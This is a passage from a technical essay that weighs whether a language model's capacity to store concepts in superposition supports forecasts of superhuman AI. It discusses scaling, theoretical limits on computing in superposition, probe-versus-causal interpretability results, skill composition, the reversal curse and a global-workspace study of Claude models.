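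A defender of Premise 3 could reply that later training only draws out abilities that pretraining created. Pachocki holds a similar view, and GPT-4.5 might have outperformed o3 if it had received the same reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, today's models already hold enough concepts for that but still need practice using them.

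### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on some tests stay near chance in smaller models and then jump in larger ones. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. If such jumps are common, a superhuman ability might appear with little warning at some larger size.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, gives a correct answer 0.1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 11% at 80% accuracy per digit, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. The model improves steadily, but its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Giving credit for each correct digit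 would remove most of the jump.

This explains the shape of the curve, but the jump can still matter in practice, because someone who needs a working program or a valid proof has little use for one that is 90% correct. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The work of Huang and colleagues suggests that a real threshold could arise because a network too narrow to keep a rare task's features doesn't learn the task at all.

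Even if every ability improved smoothly, a scaling law for loss wouldn't be enough to predict when models will outdo people. We would also need to know how loss translates into success on each task. The ten-digit example works only because it specifies the chance of getting each digit right, and nobody has a comparable number for a task like discovering a new drug.

### Progress from better algorithms

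Recent progress is harder to explain by size. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer. The article also reports that Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said recent gains depended more on better algorithms than on more computation. He added that some of the models under 10<sup>26</sup> operations had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, though computation remains important.

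Other evidence suggests that methods matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and credited it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing. Pretraining has sped up too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, so the speedup doesn't show how much better methods contributed and how much larger scale did.

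These statements are evidence against the idea that developers can improve models only by making them larger, but they don't show that Anthropic's models are small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations could train a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. Some models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Such a model can have many more parameters, and so more room for knowledge, without much more computation per token.

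The effects of size and algorithms are also hard to separate because some algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers, where a mixture of experts might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. One could credit the larger gain to the algorithm or to the scale that made it more effective.

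Better algorithms might also improve how a network stores concepts. Liu and colleagues mention nGPT, a design that fixes the length of its internal states and parameter vectors at one. This should encourage superposition, and nGPT performs better than comparable models. They expect such changes to lower the constant C in their formula, not to make the loss fall faster with width. If the width-related loss falls as 1/m, halving C reduces it as much as doubling the width, which would take nearly six times as many parameters by the Chinchilla relation. Algorithmic progress is therefore compatible with the idea that storage matters, but it makes the number of parameters a poor guide to how well a model stores concepts.

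## Why storing concepts is cheaper than computing with them

Suppose a layer has one direction for "is French" and another for "is a legal text". It stores both concepts, but nothing in the network yet responds to French contracts but not to French novels or English contracts. The network has to compute the concept "is a French legal text" from the other two. Premise 4 assumes that models can do this kind of computation with the concepts they store. The mathematics of superposition allows it, but limits computing much more tightly than storing.

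### One new concept from two stored ones

Suppose a model stores the concepts "French" and "contract", each with the value 1 if it applies to a text and 0 if it doesn't. A weighted sum of these two values plus a constant cannot produce the new concept "French contract". The sum has to be 0 for an English novel, so the constant must be 0. It also has to be 0 for a French novel and for an English contract, so both weights must be 0. The sum is then 0 for a French contract too, where it should be 1.

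A neuron can compute this logical AND in the same way as the Michael Jordan neuron, by adding the two values, subtracting one and setting negative results to zero.

Using a separate neuron to compute the AND of each pair of features soon takes too many neurons. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, while the 49,152 neurons in one of GPT-3's feed-forward blocks could cover all the pairs among only 314 features.

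The main obstacle to computing with concepts is the number of units required, not the width of the layer. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a layer with random feature directions must be for simple threshold units to read every AND of two features correctly from its state. For a million features, 100 of them active, the paper's formulas give a width of about 20,600, compared with about 6,900 for reading the features themselves. The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large layers. Tripling the width therefore makes all 500 billion pairs readable, but each pair still needs its own threshold unit.

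### How neurons can share the work

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron connects with strength 1 to a random selection of features. It adds up their values, subtracts one and sets any negative result to zero, so it is active only if at least two of its features are. A later layer can then check whether a text is both French and legal by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features.

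For example, if 49,152 neurons each have a 5% chance of connecting to each of a million features, about 123 of them will connect to both "French" and "legal". When the text is a French contract about shipping, and only "French", "legal" and "shipping" are active, all 123 neurons output at least 1. About six of them also connect to "shipping" and output 2, so the average is 1.05. When the text is a French novel about shipping, a neuron in this group is active only if it also connects to "novel" or "shipping", so the average is about 0.10. A later neuron can easily separate these two averages. Each of the 49,152 neurons also contributes to more than a billion other pairs of features.

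Sparsity keeps these errors small. As more features become active, more of them happen to have connections to the 123 neurons, and the readings rise whether or not the text is a French legal one:

| Active features | French and legal | French only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 2.40 | 1.45 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 5.90 | 4.95 | 4.01 |

A French novel with 30 active features gives a higher reading than a French contract with three, so a fixed threshold no longer works for both. Giving each neuron fewer connections would reduce the errors, but at a 1% connection rate only about five neurons would connect to both features, too few for a reliable average.

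The example also assumes that every neuron receives each feature as a separate input. In a language model the features are in superposition, so a neuron picks up interference from features it has no connection to. At GPT-3's width, a neuron that reads 50,000 random directions would get a typical error of about 2 from each active feature it doesn't read, twice the signal it has to detect.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer can overcome this interference. Their theorem gives a width proportional to the square root of the number of features, and the paper's abstract gives the two-thirds power, both ignoring logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues calculate that, even for separate inputs, the logarithmic factor in the proof is about 25 billion for a million features. If the error had to stay below 0.2, the formula would require roughly 600 billion neurons, more than one for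 each pair of features. The proof guarantees that sharing reduces the number of neurons needed only in networks far larger than any that exist, although the example shows that sharing can work at ordinary sizes when the connections are random and few features are active.

Errors can also grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that push readings back towards 0 or 1. According to their proof sketch, a network of width m could carry out long logical calculations on about m<sup>1.5</sup> features at a time. For GPT-3's width, that is roughly 1.4 million features, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Slight changes to GPT-2 small's internal state barely affect its output, which Hänni and colleagues regard as weak evidence that real models correct errors too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites more recent evidence of error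 correction for specific features in large language models.

### Why the number of parameters limits computation

The construction for all pairs computes one fixed set of outputs. A model that learns from text needs more flexibility, because its training data determine which combinations matter and what output each should produce. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how large a network must be if changing its parameters can make it perform any task in a large family.

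In one such family, every task is an ordered list of n ANDs. The order matters because later layers read each result from a particular direction. If the results for "French legal text" and "German medical text" swap places, a later layer will treat one kind of text as the other.

The proof counts tasks. Even if the n pairs are fixed, there are n! ways to order them, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. As with sets of stored facts, each order needs its own setting of the parameters, so the parameters must contain at least

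log₂ n! ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n

bits. Three outputs have six orders and need three bits. A million outputs need about 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 bits each.

Allowing mistakes doesn't remove the limit. Adler and Shavit select tasks that differ from one another on more than twice as many inputs as the network may get wrong. The network's answers still identify its task, and the number of bits still grows as n log n. For this part of the proof, they test the network on one input per pair, with only that pair's two features active. If they tested it on random pairs of active features instead, nearly every AND in a short list would be 0, so a network that always answered 0 would look accurate.

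Even if the outputs could come in any order, the parameters would still have to specify which pairs to compute. Choosing a million pairs out of 500 billion takes at least 18.9 million bits if the network makes no mistakes. For networks that may make some mistakes, Adler and Shavit prove a weaker bound, proportional to n.

Two neighbouring layers of width m have m² connections between them, so if the number of layers and the precision of each parameter are fixed, the total number of bits is proportional to m². The number of outputs can therefore grow no faster than m²/log m. A width proportional to log n is enough to store n features if the number of active features stays fixed, so the number stored can grow exponentially with the width. The limits that Garg and colleagues proved on reading many active features at once still apply.

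At GPT-3's width of 12,288, m²/log m is between 10 and 20 million, depending on the base of the logarithm. The expression for storage is 2<sup>cm</sup>, where the constant c depends on how much overlap the layer tolerates. With c = 1 it would be a number with about 3,700 digits. Limiting overlaps to 0.1, as in the earlier calculation, brings it down to about 20 trillion. The constant for computing is also unknown, so these figures show only orders of magnitude. The difference in growth is more reliable:

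| | Width 12,288 | Width 24,576 |
|---|---|---|
| Features a layer can store, with overlaps up to 0.1 | about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Outputs it can compute, as m²/log m with the constant set to 1 | about 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> | about 6 × 10<sup>7</sup> |

Doubling the width squares the first number but does not even quadruple the second.

Counting bits directly avoids the unknown constant. One of GPT-3's feed-forward blocks has about 1.2 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they can specify the order of at most about 700 million outputs. A trained block would probably not come near this limit, which is itself almost 30,000 times smaller than the 20 trillion directions available for storage.

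Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to their limit. They give each output its own random set of neurons and connect both of its inputs to that set. Each neuron adds its inputs, subtracts one and sets any negative result to zero, and the next layer averages over the set. Hänni and colleagues instead give each input a random set and use the neurons that two sets share. With at most two active features, Adler and Shavit's network computes n outputs without errors at a width of about √n log n. Each additional active feature more than doubles a factor that multiplies this width, so this method also relies on extreme sparsity.

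### What the bound leaves open

The theorem doesn't limit a single specialised function. Computing all 500 billion ANDs in one fixed order is one task, so the parameters don't have to distinguish it from others. This is why the construction by Hänni and colleagues doesn't contradict the bound.

For the same reason, a general rule can produce many concepts from few bits. If a network learned one method for combining any language with any type of document, it wouldn't need separate bits for French contracts and German prescriptions. The bound matters most for arbitrary combinations, such as which drugs are dangerous together, where knowing some of the answers isn't enough to work out the rest. A defender of Premise 4 can reply that intelligence consists largely of finding rules that replace such lists. But then a model's ability depends on which rules it has learned, and we can't tell that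 from the number of concepts it stores.

Adding layers at the same width also raises the limit, because it adds parameters. Counting all of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters at 16 bits each gives a limit of about 80 billion ordered outputs. Extra layers can also build on earlier results, and a model that reasons over several written steps can reuse the same parameters at each step.

Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it computes, which fits Olah's suggestion that the count is probably an upper bound on the number of concepts. Superposition therefore helps the weak version of the larger argument less than it first seems to, because a network needs parameters to compute its concepts as well as to store facts about them.

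### Whether training finds the shared solution

Mathematicians can choose a network's connections when they write a proof, but training has to find them. In 2022 *Toy Models of Superposition* described a small network that learned to compute the absolute values of its inputs using neurons that the inputs shared. Researchers have since argued about a similar task.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons on 100 inputs. Each input was usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The network had to output each input plus its ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so it needed to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. The obvious strategy is to give one neuron to each of 50 inputs and leave out the ReLU for the other 50. When one of those other inputs is active, its average squared error is 1/6. The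 first 50 have no error, so the average across all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution might not depend on sparsity as superposition does, so they called it compressed computation.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network carried its inputs past the neurons as 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlapped slightly, so each input leaked into the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task was equivalent to training a plain network to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where x is the list of inputs and M is a table of the leaks. The researchers never intended the neurons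 to learn the second term, which is a weighted mixture of the inputs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network's advantage over the obvious strategy disappeared. A network trained with the leaks also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without the leaks. Stronger leaks increased the advantage up to a point. The researchers could not fully explain the trained network, though. A solution they constructed from M alone beat the obvious strategy but not the trained network.

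Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both studies, then tried a different loss with Ferreira da Silva in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). Their network had no leaks and trained on the fourth power of each error instead of its square. The fourth power penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones. Suppose one network makes an error of 1 on one output and none on nine others, while another makes an error of 0.4 on all ten. The first network has the lower total with squared errors, 1 against 1.6, but the higher total with fourth powers, 1 against 0.26.

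Under squared error, the network again learned 50 functions and dropped the other 50. When the loss used the fourth power of the error instead, the network learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 26 times lower than that of the best strategy without sharing neurons. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. To check that these groups of neurons identified the inputs, the researchers moved the activity for one input onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the one for the second input. The outputs were only about 81% of the correct value, because lowering them reduced the interference with inactive outputs.

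This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, with a pattern of connections much like the one Hänni and colleagues proposed. But the network computed only twice as many functions as it had neurons, and whether it shared neurons at all depended on the loss. Language models are trained on a third loss, the average of −ln p. It also penalises large errors heavily, since it grows without limit as p approaches zero, but this doesn't show that language models learn the same solution. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to compute all pairwise ANDs, and it learned dense circuits, unlike the sparse random connections in the proof.

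### Concepts that researchers can read but the model doesn't use

Hänni and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random connections, a simple reading of the neurons can show whether any two features are both present, as long as few features are active. This holds before the network has learned anything. So even if a simple reading of a model's neurons shows that a text is both French and legal, the model may not have learned that concept.

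To see why, suppose each connection has a strength of +1 or −1, chosen by coin flip. Divide the neurons into those where "French" and "legal" have the same sign and those where they have opposite signs, and subtract the average output of the second group from that of the first. For a French contract, half of the same-sign neurons receive +2 and output 2, while the other half receive −2 and output 0, so their average output is 1. In the opposite-sign group, the two inputs cancel, so the average is 0 and the difference is 1. For a French novel, half the neurons in each group receive +1 and output 1, while the other half receive −1 and output 0. Both averages are ½, so the difference is 0. Other active features add noise, but its effect shrinks as the number of neurons grows.

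The random layer provides all the ANDs at once, but a later layer still needs parameters to select the ones it will use. Adler and Shavit's bound counts those parameters, so a model can contain many readable combinations even if only a small number affect its output. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this might explain Samuel Marks's puzzling 2024 finding that researchers could read arbitrary combinations of concepts from language models, such as whether exactly one of two unrelated properties holds.

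Researchers usually test readability with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. But a probe can succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that relies on how common a word is. A better test of whether a model uses a feature is to remove it and see if the model's behaviour changes.

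Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, factual statements with instructions to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. An existing probe could read from the model's state whether a statement was true. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that contributed most to the probe and the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only 22 of the top 200 were on both lists.

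Removing features that were on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. The experiment covers one probe in one model, and autoencoder features are an imperfect guide to what the model represents. Even so, most of the features that helped the probe detect truth had little effect on the model's answers.

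A probe can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the parts of the state that corresponded to the objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

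## Whether knowing many concepts leads to new combinations of them

A model limited to the combinations of concepts in its training text might repeat what people have already worked out, but it would rarely outdo them. Premise 4 therefore requires that models can also combine concepts in ways that are not in that text. There is good evidence that they can, but knowing many concepts is not enough by itself.

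### Why training text cannot contain every combination

A thousand skills, such as using a metaphor or resolving a pronoun, form 499,500 pairs, about 41 billion sets of four and about 8 trillion sets of five. Training text of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 billion passages of 100 tokens. If each passage showed a different set of four skills, the text could cover all 41 billion, but real text repeats common combinations and leaves out rare ones. Even with no repetition, the text could cover less than 2% of the sets of five. A model that succeeds on most random sets of five must therefore be producing combinations that were not in its training text.

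Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a reason to expect new combinations of concepts from models that predict text well. They treat language as a huge collection of short texts, each of which takes several skills to understand, and assume those skills are a random selection from a long list. In one of their examples, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To know who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, follow a causal link and know something about demonstrations.

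The theory measures understanding with multiple-choice questions. If people answer a question with certainty, a model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. All of this is excess loss, meaning loss that a better model could remove. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on such questions closely track a model's excess loss on ordinary text. That excess loss roughly halves when the model and its training data both grow tenfold.

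A model with a low overall error rate may still fail completely at some skills. But each text uses a random selection of skills, so the model's errors count against many of them, and it can do much worse than average on only a limited share. If the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and each text uses eight skills, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 31% on at least 80% of the skills.

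The guarantee extends to combinations of skills in larger models. Suppose a model ten times larger makes mistakes on only 5% of texts. If we join the texts in random pairs, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake, which matches the smaller model's rate on single texts. Each joined text uses 16 random skills, or eight random pairs of skills. So the guarantee that held for single skills in the smaller model holds for pairs in the larger one. Another tenfold increase extends it to sets of four, so a model 100 times larger would go from 1,000 skills to most of the 41 billion sets of four.

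This is strong theoretical support for Premise 4, but the result depends little on the number of skills. The list of skills only has to be much shorter than the list of texts, and competence extends to larger sets of skills because the loss falls. The theory also assumes the scaling law and doesn't explain how a network combines skills.

Arora and Goyal's theory also assumes that the skills in a text are selected at random, but real texts often combine metaphor with irony and rarely combine protein chemistry with medieval law. Because a rare combination barely affects the average loss, the exceptions that the theory's guarantee allows could include the combinations nobody has written about. Arora and Goyal note that their measure of competence doesn't cover texts that differ in kind from the training text.

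### Testing random combinations

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) is a test based on the counting argument. It uses 101 language skills that Wikipedia describes and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. In each task, the model gets a random topic and a number of random skills, and has to write a few sentences on the topic that show all the skills. One task was to write about duelling using a self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist whose victory was as certain as an object's fall to the ground, who was nimble like most duellists of such renown, and who could lose only because of uneven ground. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average for tasks with four skills.

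Most models of the time struggled to combine three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. The size of the training text limits how many of these answers it could have copied. Yu and colleagues recommend a version of the test that drops 17 common skills, and the remaining 84 form about 31 million sets of five. A typical topic word makes up about one in a million words, so it would appear about 11 million times in 11 trillion words of training text. Even if every mention came with a different set of five skills from the list, the text would cover only about a third of the sets for that topic. Using estimates of how common the skills are, Yu and colleagues concluded that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills, and most of those with six, used a new combination of skills and topic.

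GPT-4 was also one of the two models that graded the answers, so the grading may have favoured its own style, although people checked samples. The scores are from 2023 and don't show the limits of current models, which have since produced new results in mathematics. A more lasting weakness of the test is that rhetorical skills are fairly easy to combine. A sentence can contain both a metaphor and a syllogism without either changing the other, whereas a scientific idea often has to change how another one applies.

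*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) tested whether training on examples makes models better at combining skills. The researchers trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on texts by GPT-4 that combined up to three skills. The models then got better at combining four and five skills, and at combining skills that the training texts had left out. Since those texts could not have taught them the omitted skills, the improvement came from learning how to combine skills they already had.

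### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

Models can also store a fact and fail to use it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The models learned to give the description when prompted with the name, but when they were prompted with the description, the right name was no more likely than a random one, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts. GPT-4 showed the same weakness with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

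The way networks store facts helps explain why a model can recall a fact in one order but not the other. In Sanderson and Sun's example, a neuron responds to the name Michael Jordan and adds the direction for basketball. Linking basketball back to Jordan takes other parameters, which ordinary training is unlikely to adjust unless some text gives the fact in that order.

The training method makes a large difference. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps using the text on both sides. GLM was right about 80% of the time on one reversal task, while Llama was never right. Changing Llama's training method raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

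Training on more text is a less reliable fix. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversal tasks than models given standard training with the same amount of computation. This also matters for Premise 3, because if larger models mainly add rare knowledge, much of it will be facts that appear in only one order in the training text.

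The failure is one of recall rather than logic, since models can reverse a fact that appears in their prompt. A model that reasons in writing can also work around the failure by listing directors it knows and recalling what each one directed, but this replaces a single recall with a search that takes longer the more candidates there are.

### Questions that join two facts

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions that join two facts, such as the birthplace of the person who won a certain prize. When a model could answer both parts separately, it still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. This share didn't shrink as the models grew, even though larger models knew more facts.

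Mikita Balesni and colleagues later trained models on invented facts that appeared in separate documents. Without written reasoning, the models did no better than chance on questions that required combining two of these facts. They did much better when they could write down the intermediate answer. Even without written reasoning, they could combine an invented fact with one from their original training.

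One likely reason is the order of the layers. To work out the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a model has to get from webs to spiders and then from spiders to eight. If it stores the second fact in a layer before the one where "spider" becomes available, the fact comes too early to help. A model can avoid this by storing the same fact at several depths, but that uses more parameters.

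Newer models do much better on familiar facts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the paper's two-step questions correctly without writing out the intermediate step. A high score alone doesn't prove that the model combined two facts, because its training text may have directly stated, for example, how many legs web-spinning animals have. The researchers therefore looked for the intermediate step inside the model.

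### The concepts a model reasons with

The study searched for internal patterns that a model can put into words. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated how much a slight change in the internal state would raise the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this over 1,000 passages to separate what a pattern generally leads the model to say from its effect in one context. This produced one direction for every token. Measuring an internal state along all these directions gives a ranked list of words.

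For the question about the animal that spins webs, the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such replacements produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

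To check whether the spider direction already contains part of the answer "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to have used the concept of a spider before it had the number. This fits Bricken's idea that reasoning is a chain of associations.

The word directions carry only a small part of what the model represents. The researchers built a separate direction for each intermediate concept from the model's average state on texts that imply it. The word directions accounted for 10% to 15% of this direction's variance, yet swapping that part alone changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer as expected in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the word part fixed.

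The model can also use a concept in this format for several purposes. Swapping France for China in the same way changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Such swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with facts about countries but in none of 48 with relations between numbers. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or its number concepts may not match the directions for number words.

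Some of the model's processing bypasses this set. When the researchers replaced Spanish with French in the set while the model read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, lowered accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests of knowledge.

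Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces these results with a comparison to the brain, which controls posture and breathing without a person's awareness. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that many specialised processes share a small workspace, and that people can report whatever is in it and reason with it.

### How small the workspace is

The researchers measured how much fits into the workspace by giving the model lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were present at any time, and new words displaced old ones. When the list contained 80 words from one category, nearly all of them were present after the model had read the first few, including ones it had not read yet. This suggests that the model was representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate words.

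| What one counts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Number |
|---|---|
| Features in a sparse autoencoder's list for one layer | 1 million |
| Features on the list that line up with the workspace | at most about 150,000 |
| Word directions active at once | about 25 |
| Unrelated words present at once, over all the middle layers | about 6 |
| Unrelated words present at once in a single layer | 1 or 2 |

The workspace holds a tiny fraction of the store at any moment, though the exact ratios mean little because the researchers chose the length of the first list. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare the workspace with human working memory, which typically holds three or four items. They suspect 25 overcounts the separate ideas, because several words can describe one object or scene.

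Demanding tasks take up more of this workspace. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and calculating 3² − 2. The fruits and the arithmetic almost never appeared at the same token, and the answer reached the top of the word lists in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the workspace changes with model size, so there is no evidence yet that models that hold more concepts have larger workspaces.

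The method misses concepts that have no single-token name, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the researchers selected patterns for their effect on the model's output, so it is no surprise that those patterns affect its reports. Hoel adds that a simpler method finds much of the same structure. An early outside analysis of open models found no sharp division into input, workspace and output layers, though Hoel cautions against relying on it.

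These objections mainly concern the comparison with consciousness. Hoel accepts that such patterns may be useful for reasoning in several steps, which is what matters for Premise 4. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda finds the swaps of intermediate concepts compelling but regards the word directions as a rough approximation of the model's real working memory. When Nanda's team repeated the work on an open Qwen model, swapping the intermediate concept was about as effective as swapping the answer on some questions, which weakens the evidence for two separate steps in those cases.

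### What written reasoning adds

Each pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, and a step that depends on an earlier result must happen in a later layer. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the word list first, then 42 about 8% further through the network, and 49 in the final layers. The workspace covers roughly the middle half of the layers, so at that pace it would have room for about seven steps in a row.

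Writing removes this limit. Once the model writes down 42, the number enters at the first layer, so the whole network is available for the next step. The text also keeps earlier results, so they don't have to stay in the workspace. This fits another result from the removal experiment, in which Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

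Small errors can still make a long chain of steps fail. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never checks its work, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time.

The model also has to choose which concepts to combine. If a model spent 100 tokens on each of the 500 billion pairs among a million concepts, it would write 50 trillion tokens, only a few times the size of a large training dataset. Sets of three would take about 330,000 times as many tokens, and doubling the number of concepts would multiply the total for sets of three by eight. Knowing more concepts therefore makes more discoveries possible but makes a blind search for them much harder. Models need some sense of which combinations are promising, and reinforcement learning can reward them for developing it.

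### Whether a large store could be badly organised

Two networks can produce the same output with very different internal structures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) examined small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used ordinary training to make other networks draw the same pictures. Changing one connection in a bred network often altered the picture in a meaningful way, such as opening the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the trained networks tended to distort the whole picture.

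Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces. It is also entangled because it mixes things that should vary independently. They suggest that large models may have the same fault, and that it could make them worse at generalising, being creative and learning new things. If so, a model could hold more concepts than any person and still combine them poorly. One-directional recall looks like a mild case, since the model learns a single fact as two separate links.

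However, a network that draws one picture gains little from reusable parts. A language model has to use the same concept in millions of contexts, so training on varied text should reward shared structure more. Structure that looks tangled in individual neurons may also be orderly along directions that combine many neurons, a possibility Kumar and colleagues discuss in an appendix.

The workspace experiments give mixed evidence. A single direction for France worked for questions about capitals, languages and continents, as a well-organised store of concepts should allow. The experiments failed with numbers, which could mean that arithmetic is more fragmented or only that the method tested the wrong directions. To tell which, researchers would have to find the directions the model uses for numbers and test whether each one works across different calculations.

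## What superhuman results and forecasts of superintelligence rest on

According to Premise 5, a model that stores enough concepts and can compute with and combine them will exceed human ability in virtually every domain. No AI system has done that yet, but several have each surpassed the best people at one kind of work. The chess program AlphaZero did so with a far smaller network than today's leading language models have.

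### AlphaZero's small network

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. It later played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a program already much stronger than any person, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

Nearly all the parameters of AlphaZero's chess network are in 38 layers of about 590,000 each, for a total of 22 million. GPT-3 has almost 8,000 times as many. If AlphaZero's network could store 2 bits per parameter, as language models did when they learned invented biographies, it could hold about 45 million bits, less than a twentieth of Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers.

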